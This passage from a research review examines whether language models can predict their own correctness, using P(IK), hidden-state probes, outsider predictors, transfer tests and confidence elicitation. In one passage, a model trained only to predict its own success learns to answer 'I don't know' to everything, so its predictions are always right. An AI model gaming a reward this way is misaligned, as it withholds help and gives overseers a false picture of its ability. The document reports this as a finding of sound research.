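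*Generalized Correctness Models* argues that a model has little opportunity to learn how well it performs. Developers try to keep a model's own output out of its pretraining text, and its performance depends on settings it has no information about. For example, storing the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B at lower precision barely changed its accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (65.6% before and 64.8% after), but 20% of the questions switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Raising the temperature of Qwen2.5 7B from 0 to 0.7 switched 8.7% of the questions.

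Temperature changes the probabilities after the last layer, so it doesn't affect the hidden states for a question. Lower precision does affect them, and the changed states could still show what the compressed model can recall.

A tie between a model and an outsider can also hide real self-knowledge. A more capable outsider may recognize more of the subjects in the questions and judge their difficulty better, which could offset the advantage of the model's private information.

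A tie also doesn't prove that the forecasts are only about the question. A teacher who has marked a pupil's homework for years may predict the pupil's next result as well as the pupil can, but the teacher is still using knowledge of that pupil.

### Two models with the same design

Kadavath and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset. Model B trained on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to give P(IK) for trivia questions, then looked at the test questions that only one model answered correctly.

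| Which model was right | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher probabilities on average to the questions it could answer, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models should give about the same average in each row. These differences are small, and both models still gave an average below 0.5 to questions they had answered correctly.

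Each model had learned P(IK) from its own record of right and wrong answers, which could have taught it, for example, that it does better on geography than on film. An outsider could learn the same thing from that record, so this result does not require privileged knowledge.

A second experiment therefore kept the record fixed and changed the model that learned from it. The researchers trained both A and B on A's record, then trained fresh copies of both on B's record. The two models predicted A's success equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846.

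B might be the better learner, which would help it on both records. Averaging the two models' advantages on their own records cancels out any such difference. The advantage was 0.000 for A and 0.026 for B, an average of 0.013. With only one pair of models, an advantage this small could have arisen by chance in training.

### What the wording alone can predict

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer each question correctly. The classifier's input came from a separate sentence encoder, a small network (22.7 million parameters) that turns a text into a list of numbers. The encoder can represent a question's subject area and form, but it is too small to hold many facts. The researchers call the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect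 (AQE) and subtract it from the score of a probe of Llama's own hidden states. The remainder is their estimate of Llama's self-awareness.

Several features of a question can help such a classifier. Llama may be better at science than at history. A random guess on a question with two options has a 50% chance of being right. Some datasets also list only one of several right answers, so the others are marked wrong. For example, a dataset may accept only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician.

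To reduce these shortcuts, the researchers removed two-option questions or tested the predictors on subjects not in their training data. The table gives AUROCs for three datasets before and after these changes.

| Questions | Probe of Llama's hidden states | Wording only (AQE) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.703 | 0.576 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 |
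| Mintaka, new subject areas and no two-option questions | 0.728 | 0.616 |
| Explain (longer answers), original | 0.847 | 0.694 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.686 | 0.619 |

On the original ParaRel questions, predictions based only on the wording achieved 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. On new subject areas, they achieved 37%. Both scores fell, but the wording-only score fell further, so the difference between them grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On Explain, the difference shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

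The remainder probably overstates self-knowledge. A tiny encoder may be unable to tell a famous painter from an obscure one, whereas Llama or any other large model could, so the subtraction counts this general knowledge as Llama's self-awareness. The much larger text encoder that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used did better than the probe on five of six models. Subtracting one AUROC from another also assumes that the two kinds of information add up, which need not be true.

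Seo and colleagues found better evidence that a simpler signal carries information about the model. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token of the answer. On the altered Mintaka questions, this confidence score had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.728 for the probe. A single number can hold little information about a question's subject area, so the score is less likely to rely on that shortcut. But a question with few plausible answers could also raise the score.

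In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found even less information about correctness in the hidden states of Qwen3 1.7B. He wrote 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some had well-known answers, some had obscure ones, and some concerned events after the model's training data ended. He compared a probe with the best of four predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words, its length and any year it mentioned. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher on all the questions, 3.0 points higher on those about earlier events, and 2.5 points lower on the obscure ones. These differences were no larger than the normal variation between test runs.

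One of the four predictors the probe had to beat also used Kazei's own classification of each question as well known, obscure or recent, which is a strong hint about difficulty. The hidden states also compared more favourably on other datasets. On PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe of Llama 3.2 3B beat the question features by 21 to 25 points. This was 5.7 times Qwen's margin on PopQA and 2.2 times its margin on TriviaQA, so Qwen's margin on TriviaQA was about ten points.

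Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on the other models describe no such training. This might explain Llama's larger margin. But none of these margins shows that a model has privileged knowledge, because a second language model might also have beaten the simple question features.

### Learning from other models' records

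*Generalized Correctness Models* trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 69.0% accuracy.

The tie is less informative than it seems because both models did only slightly better than always predicting "yes". Llama answered about 66% of the questions correctly, so that strategy would have been right about 66% of the time. Two weak predictors can tie even if the hidden states of one contain information that it did not learn to use in training.

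When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 72% of the questions correctly. A predictor's general knowledge therefore mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers.

The researchers then trained a general predictor, built from Qwen3 8B, on the marked answers of eight models. They compared it with eight specific predictors, each trained on one model's answers. All the predictors received both the question and the answer. The general predictor had a higher AUROC for every model, by 0.041 on average. It also beat a specific predictor on Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers it had not been trained on, by 0.876 to 0.853.

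These results show that the signs of a correct answer are much the same across models. In another version, where the predictor received just the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847.

These results are weaker evidence against privileged knowledge, because the specific predictors were also built from Qwen3 8B. The predictor trained on Llama's answers was therefore a different model predicting Llama's success, so it did not test whether Llama can judge itself. In predicting Qwen3 8B's own success, the general predictor scored 0.867 and the specific one 0.835, but both started from Qwen3 8B and could use whatever private information it contains. The general predictor scored higher because it was trained on more records.

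The direct comparison between Qwen and Llama is therefore the more relevant evidence for the sceptics. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a similar result for behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. Models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about AI agents in general.

### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary test sets hide privileged knowledge because models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on 77–83% of the questions in each factual set, and on 72% and 82% of the problems in the two maths sets.

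Suppose Llama and Qwen agree in this way on 80 of 100 questions. A probe of Llama's hidden states might detect Llama's successes perfectly but contain no information about Qwen. If it predicted the same result for Qwen each time, it would be right on 80 questions. The probe would then appear to contain information about Qwen, although it used only Llama's privileged knowledge about itself.

To remove this advantage, the researchers tested the probes on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They trained the probes on all kinds of questions, because a probe trained only on these could have learned to detect the outsider's success and predict the opposite for the model.

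Each probe read the hidden state at the end of the question and predicted whether a particular model would answer correctly. The researchers compared a probe of that model's own states with probes of the other two models and of an embedding model, which represents text as numbers and does not answer questions. The table shows the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe from another model, averaged over layers. Each range covers the datasets of that kind.

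| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On all the factual questions together, only Gemma's own probe had an advantage. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they may simply represent questions better. On the disagreements, all three models' own probes had a statistically significant advantage in every factual dataset, but not in maths.

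Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%, but this is a share of the gap between the best outsider's score and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best outsider scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The gain of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap. Given one question that Gemma got right and one that it got wrong, its own probe would rank them correctly only 53% of the time.

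Averaging over layers understates the advantage that a model's own states have at the best layer. They had no advantage in early layers, but a consistent one appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model and then grew. At the best layers, it ranged from 0.030 to 0.081 across the three models. This pattern fits the idea that early layers process the words of the question and later layers retrieve what that model has learned. For maths, there was no consistent advantage at any depth, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which any capable model can represent.

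The researchers also tested a larger model, Qwen3 32B. For disagreements, its own probe had an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka.

One objection is that questions on which models disagree are unusually difficult, and a model's own probe might do better on difficult questions for some reason unrelated to self-knowledge. The researchers reply that extra difficulty should lower every probe's score by a similar amount.

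But choosing only disagreements puts the outsider's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, the outsider fails whenever the model succeeds, so any sign of the outsider's own success misleads the probe and lowers its score. Some outsiders did score slightly below 0.5. The advantage therefore comes partly from a helpful signal in the model's own states and partly from a misleading one in the outsider's. It is still evidence that hidden states contain signals specific to one model, but it probably exaggerates how much the model's own signal adds.

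Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the ordinary signal comes from a question's subject. They replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. On factual questions, these probes kept 54–75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On school maths problems, they kept none of it, presumably because words such as "savings account" give little indication of how hard a calculation is. The test does not show whether the names were familiar to one model in particular or to most models.

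### Why models fail on the same facts

The agreement between models could come from gaps in the text they all learn from. Aijaz and colleagues examined this with 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, each with separately written questions in Arabic and English. They tested five models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language.

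The overlap between two models' lists of facts is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap between models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known facts.

For example, suppose two models each know 15 of 100 facts, and only five of those facts are known to both. At least one model knows 25 facts, so the overlap in what they know is 5/25, or 0.20. Both lack 75 facts, and at least one lacks 95, so the overlap in what they do not know is 75/95, or 0.79. The models agree on 80 of the 100 facts, even though each lacks 10 of the 15 facts the other knows.

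Some of the overlap in unknown facts is expected by chance, because two long lists drawn from the same 100 facts must share many entries. If the models in the example had each learned 15 facts at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.08 for known facts and 0.74 for unknown ones. In the real data, the overlap was 5 to 12 times the chance level for known facts, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones. Models know the same facts much more often than chance would predict, although each knows many that the others do not.

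Random sampling does not explain most of the differences in what models know. When the researchers tested the same model twice, its two lists of known facts had an overlap of 0.87, well above the overlap between different models. They suggest that the models' training data lack many of the same facts, and that models differ in which rarely mentioned facts they learn. They could not check this against the training data.

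This makes it easy for an outsider to predict failure. If one model did not know a fact, a model from another family also did not know it in 76–99% of cases. But most facts were unknown anyway, so predicting failure this way was only 4 to 22 percentage points better than calling every fact unknown.

The same explanation applies less well to ordinary trivia, where models know many more of the answers. Agreement on trivia must depend more on widely known facts.

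Aijaz and colleagues' probes scored highly, but this does not show whether the models have privileged knowledge. For each of three models, they trained the probes on 5,000 facts, half of which the model knew and half of which it never answered correctly in eight samples. They left out the uncertain facts, which made the task easier. Question length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.58, so it does not explain the probes' success. But the controls did not include a probe of another model's hidden states, which might have done nearly as well because the models failed on many of the same facts.

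### What remains of each premise

Self-knowledge should be expected to give a model an advantage over an outsider only if the outsider has the same training record and represents the question about as well. The crossed training runs and the tests by Ashuach and colleagues come closest to these conditions. Comparisons with a small text encoder or a list of question features are too easy for the model, and a predictor with eight models' records has an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge.

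For ordinary test questions and maths, outsiders are largely as good as the model itself at judging whether it knows the answer. The model does very slightly better on factual questions on which similar models disagree.

The sceptics' conclusion is therefore too strong for factual questions. Most of the signal that predicts success is available to other models, but a small part is specific to the model that will answer. This limits how useful the signal is for choosing between two models. The choice affects accuracy only when one model would answer correctly and the other would not, and on those questions even a model's own probe does little better than guessing.

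## Whether a learned predictor works on new subjects

Probes and P(IK) predictors learn from marked answers, and nobody can mark answers on every subject in advance. A predictor trained on trivia will eventually be used on a question about tax law. Its ability to handle subjects it wasn't trained on is called transfer. Researchers measure transfer by training a predictor on one kind of question and scoring it on another, without further training.

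A predictor can fail on a new subject in two ways. It may still rank the questions well but give numbers that are too high or too low, like Forecaster B in the earlier example. A small set of marked answers from the new subject would then be enough to correct the numbers. Or it may give nearly the same number to every question, whether or not the model can answer it. In that case it no longer ranks the questions well, and adjusting the numbers won't fix this.

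### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues found both kinds of failure in 2022. They trained one version of their P(IK) predictor on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, last-word prediction (LAMBADA) and Python functions. They trained neither version on school maths problems (GSM8K). The table shows both versions' AUROC and Brier scores for the 52-billion-parameter model.

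| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

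A predictor trained only on trivia could still rank arithmetic questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864), yet its Brier score was worse. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC by only 0.059 but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042, so the predictor's main problem was its level of confidence. On new tasks, it was mostly underconfident.

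The predictor did badly on LAMBADA, where it gave low scores to nearly every passage. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by scoring every passage 0.5. This may be because the passages come from stories about unknown characters. A predictor that had learned to give low scores to text with unfamiliar names would score these passages low, even though the missing word often appears earlier in the passage.

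The gains on arithmetic, LAMBADA and code reflect training directly on those tasks. Only GSM8K tests whether more varied training helps on an unseen task, and the AUROC there rose from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration also improved, although the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should because the model failed most of the problems, so predicting a low chance of success was usually right.

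### From facts to mathematics

The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built in 2025 show a similar divide within mathematics. They trained each probe on trivia and tested it on five other sets of questions, alongside their predictor that uses only the question's wording. These are average AUROCs over the six models, calculated from the published results.

| Test questions | Probe of hidden states | Text-only predictor |
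|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Winners of Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia but worse on every other set except GSM8K. It had presumably learned which trivia topics each model was bad at, which would not help it predict performance on sums. The probe must have learned something more general, since it could not have learned from trivia which sums are hard. But on GSM8K's word problems, both predictors were close to guessing.

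Hidden states do contain information about whether a model will solve a word problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset, and each did reasonably well on new questions from its own dataset. But the directions they found for the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a question's score on one direction carried little information about its score on another. The exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which were more similar to each other and to the one for trivia. The researchers suspect that some of these directions reflect quirks of a dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers.

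Training a predictor isn't always necessary. On simple sums, the confidence percentages Llama 3.3 70B stated had an AUROC of 0.913, better than its probe's 0.835.

Studies from 2026 found that learned predictors do not transfer reliably between domains. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on other datasets from the same domain, especially within mathematics, but not consistently when they were trained on facts and tested on mathematical reasoning. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to transfer predictors between factual recall, logic and mathematics, but the improvements in calibration were too erratic to show any trend. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) suggests that signals of truth in answers a model has already written are also partly specific to the task.

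*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that most probes largely failed outside their training data. It plotted Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for trivia answers along the directions that best separated good answers from bad ones in the training examples. The further the training examples were from trivia, the more the two groups overlapped. Recalibration can't fix this overlap, because the probe ranks some bad answers above good ones. A probe could also look substantially more robust if a language model marked long answers in both training and testing than if an automatic text comparison did.

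No single kind of input ensures that a predictor works on new subjects. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), predictors using hidden states did well on the data they had trained on, but the inputs that worked best on new tasks differed between models.

### A spreadsheet of mistakes

These results don't show what a predictor learns from marked answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) illustrate two possibilities with an analogy. Alice dabbles in many languages. Someone with a spreadsheet of how often she makes mistakes in each language could recognize the language from its sound and look up how likely she is to err, without understanding a word. Or they could learn the languages and follow what she says.

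Kapoor and colleagues trained models to judge answers the models had already given, using about 20,000 marked answers from 16 datasets. Some versions were probes that left the model unchanged. Others also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how the model processes text. The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, but the best version, which used adapters, did about as well on those subjects as on others. After training on multiple-choice questions, it also judged answers to open questions better than a probe trained on open questions.

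To test how much of the predictor's skill came from recognizing error-prone questions, the researchers kept the labels in the training data but replaced the model's answers with wrong ones. A label of "correct" might now sit beside a false answer, so the predictor could learn only from how the labels related to the questions. A predictor trained this way did about as well as a probe, and significantly worse than one trained on the real answers. Recognizing error-prone questions therefore accounts for a good part of the skill, but not all of it.

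The rest of what the training added seems to be an ability to check any model's answers, which need not involve self-knowledge. Mistral 7B, once trained, was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B was. A predictor that sees only the question has no answer to check, so if it transfers to a new subject, it must be using some other signal.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency far away

In 2026, Yax and colleagues identified a likely candidate for that signal. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from a test of academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), a medical exam (MedMCQA) and a set of sums the researchers generated. Two of these sets had both a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five datasets.

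The researchers split each dataset by topic and kept some topics out of training. The excluded topics were computer science, history and philosophy for the academic test, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin for the medical exam. They gave each model adapters and a probe at its last layer, then trained these to reduce the gap between the probe's output and the model's accuracy. Accuracy here means the probability the original model assigns to the correct option, so it can take any value from 0 to 1.

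Before training, the percentages that models stated had almost no relation to their accuracy on the held-out topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from a trained probe rather than stated percentages, so the difference isn't purely an effect of training.

Yax and colleagues compared it with output consistency, which they calculate from the probabilities p₁, …, p_M that the model gives to the M options:

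consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If all the options are equally likely, H equals ln M and consistency is 0. If one option has all the probability, H is 0 and consistency is 1. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

Suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the options are oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon. It gives oxygen a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Then H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.168. Since ln 4 ≈ 1.386, consistency is 1 − 0.168 / 1.386 ≈ 0.88. The correct answer is nitrogen, so accuracy is 0.01.

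| Model's state | Probability of oxygen | Probability of nitrogen | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably wrong | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Reliably right | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecast based on accuracy would separate the top two rows completely, while one based on consistency would give both the same high score and give only the guess a low one.

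On the medical questions, trained confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was strongly overconfident on many questions it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, the model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Most of the other models showed the same difference between the two subjects.

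The correlation of 0.81 is still high. If a model is usually right when it consistently picks one option, its consistency is a fair guide to its accuracy, and the guide improves as the model's knowledge increases. The method fails on questions where the model consistently picks the wrong option.

Arithmetic was different because its held-out topic closely resembled the training topics. The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, while the training questions included additions and subtractions of the same size and multiplications by two- and three-digit numbers. To check whether this similarity was the cause, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on academic and medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency more closely than accuracy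 on the other datasets too, so testing on arithmetic does not by itself produce accuracy tracking.

The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data, using the average distance to the 100 most similar training questions. The farther away a question was, the more closely confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). Arithmetic questions probably account for much of that relationship. When the researchers repeated the study with the probe halfway through the network, the models' confidence on sums no longer tracked accuracy much better than consistency, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07.

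The order in which the models learned fits the same account. On academic and medical questions, their confidence first came to track how consistent their answers were, both on training questions and on new topics. With more training, their confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on new topics. The models had learned how well they did on particular training questions.

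### Whether the model reads its own state

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a form of first-person metacognition, because the model reads out how concentrated its own beliefs are. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person metacognition, in which the model learns from its record how well it does on certain topics, as an outside observer could.

The third-person half of this reading implies that an observer with a record of results but no access to the model's internals should do well on familiar subjects and badly on new ones. The text-only predictor in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is such an observer, and its average AUROC fell from 0.81 on trivia to 0.44 on sums. The success of the general predictor in *Generalized Correctness Models*, which learned from several models' records, also fits this half.

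The first-person half is harder to establish. The probe sat at the last layer, from which the model computes its answer probabilities, so it could have picked up consistency there without any earlier judgement. Results from a probe placed halfway through the network make this unlikely. Its confidence was less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.73, but it tracked consistency on academic and medical questions as strongly as the last-layer probe did. The signal is therefore available well before the last layer.

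That still doesn't make it private. Models tend to agree on which questions are easy, and they are probably most consistent on those, so another model might predict Qwen's consistency nearly as well as Qwen can. Comparisons with other models have mostly measured correctness, not consistency. One could train Llama to predict Qwen's accuracy and test it on a very different subject. If Llama's predictions followed its own consistency rather than Qwen's, that would be good evidence for the first-person reading.

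If this interpretation is right, it may explain why probes trained on trivia work for simple sums but fail on word problems. A model can settle on the answer to "5 plus 2" by the end of the question, and a probe could detect how settled it is. A word problem takes several steps to solve, so the model may not yet have a settled answer for a probe to detect at the end of the question.

A model can also learn to state a confidence level that reflects how consistent its answers are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to do this. The first attempt failed because the researchers had filtered out questions with inconsistent answers, which left too little variety in the confidence levels to learn from. Without the filter, the stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the model's output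 probabilities. Training on shuffled confidence levels gave 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each question with its own level. This was an exploratory result from one training run of one small model.

Consistency limits how good such reports can be. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured agreement across samples in twelve combinations of model, test and setting. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in all twelve, but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.6. In one comparison, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A predictor that learned to track consistency would be confident about most of those errors.

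### Training a model to report what it knows

Yax and colleagues read confidence from a probe, but their trained model could no longer answer questions. In February 2026, Park and colleagues introduced Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), which aims for one model that can both answer questions and estimate its confidence. They tested it on a wider range of new questions.

ESMA trains a model by scoring its answer to a question together with its reply to "Do you know the answer?", which it gives in a separate conversation. Ordinary training corrects one output at a time. In each round, ESMA makes 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters and tests each copy on 256 trivia questions. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a yes or no that matches whether it answered correctly. ESMA then moves the original model's parameters towards the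 changes that scored best, and repeats this 750 times.

Giving the model a point for each correct answer matters. When Park and colleagues rewarded it only for correctly predicting whether its answer would be right, it learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, so a prediction of "no" was always accurate.

Qwen2.5 models were trained on trivia and tested without further training on four other datasets. FreebaseQA also contains trivia, NQ Open and WebQuestions consist of questions people asked a search engine, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions that need some reasoning. The table gives d′, which measures how well a model's yes or no separates its right answers from its wrong ones, before and after training.

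| Test questions | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 → 1.12 | 0.27 → 1.17 | 0.73 → 0.99 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.68 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.08 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.53 |

Discrimination improved in every case. The two smaller models improved least on the science questions, where their discrimination remained poor. The largest model improved most on those questions, but its d′ was still lower there than on any other dataset. Park and colleagues point out that people often can't tell whether they will solve a reasoning problem until they try, so a judgement made in advance may be based on less information.

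Discrimination sometimes improved without the model saying yes at a suitable rate. On NQ Open, the 3-billion-parameter model's d′ rose from 0.34 to 0.84, but its yes or no matched the result on only 62% of questions, down from 83%. The published figures imply that it said yes to about 48% of the questions and answered only 23% correctly. It was trained on trivia questions, about half of which it answered correctly, and it seems to have kept saying yes at a similar rate on NQ Open. P(IK) had the same problem on arithmetic, except that its confidence was too low instead of too high.

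Calibration can also improve with little gain in AUROC. Park and colleagues tried a training method by Kapoor and colleagues designed to improve calibration. It cut the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on trivia from 73.3% to 2.1%, but raised the AUROC only from 0.601 to 0.640. ESMA brought the AUROC to 0.755.

Transfer to other languages was weaker. After training in English, the smallest model's d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. But the model answered only 6% of the Chinese questions, 2% of the Korean ones and 8% of the Spanish ones correctly, so these values are based on few correct answers. Still, they suggest that the model learned more than a habit tied to English wording.

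Transfer does not require the evolutionary method. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, raised the smallest model's d′ to 0.70 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on FreebaseQA, although its gains were smaller than ESMA's on nearly every test. With ordinary training on examples of the correct yes or no, d′ reached only 0.40 on TriviaQA.

These scores don't show whether the models learned to report accuracy or consistency. A model that answers yes whenever it consistently gives the same answer would also improve on new datasets, new languages and newly taught facts, because consistency is available for any question. Testing the trained models on questions where they consistently give the same wrong answer would help separate the two possibilities, because only a model that tracks consistency should answer yes to them.

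## How the way of asking changes the self-assessment

A model can have useful information about whether it knows an answer and still report it badly. In the study of questions about tables mentioned earlier, a Gemini model's P(True) was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, while its stated confidence separated them well. It therefore helps to distinguish the signal, which is whatever information about correctness the model computes, from the report that a particular method gets from the model.

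Researchers measure a model's self-assessment in four main ways. They read the probabilities the model gives to listed options, ask it to state its confidence, train a probe on its hidden states, or give it a choice with consequences, such as whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate.

### Choosing from a list

In a multiple-choice test, the probability a model gives to each option can serve as its confidence in that option. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and had the model reply with a letter. In this format, their largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which spells out the options without letter labels. One likely reason is that a letter is a single token, while a spelled-out option usually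 takes several.

The researchers then replaced the last option in each question of MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples did not help.

Comparing options is easier than judging one alone because it requires only how likely they are relative to each other. Suppose a model asked for the capital of an obscure district assigns a 10% probability to one town, 1% to each of three others, and the remaining 87% to various other towns. If the question lists the first four towns and one of them must be right, the first town's probability becomes 0.10 / 0.13, or 77%. That figure can be perfectly calibrated, even though the model would rarely have named the town without the list.

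If "none of the above" replaces one of the unlikely towns, the list may no longer contain the answer. The model's own estimates still give the first town only a 10% chance, and they give "none of the above" 88%. If the model still compares only the named towns with one another, it will be far too confident in the first.

The 2022 models may have had the information they needed to answer questions with a "none of the above" option but failed to use it in that format. The largest model was well calibrated when it judged single options as true or false, so its trouble with "none of the above" could be partly a bias against choosing that phrase.

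The wording of a statement also affects the probabilities a model gives. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested several measures of confidence on 16 language models, most of which were overconfident. The best-calibrated measures accounted for how a model's judgement changed when the researchers rephrased a statement.

### Stating confidence in words or numbers

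In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained language models to express in words their confidence about arithmetic. Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that large models trained on human feedback could state calibrated confidence when asked. Xiong and colleagues compared ways to elicit confidence and reported in 2024 that stated confidence and token probabilities differed in calibration.

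The scale on which a model states its confidence can affect how well that confidence predicts whether its answers are right. In their study of how stated confidence arises, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate its trivia answers with phrases such as "almost certain", which gave an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. A shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 did worse, with an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.68. The differences are small, and the prompts differed in more than the scale.

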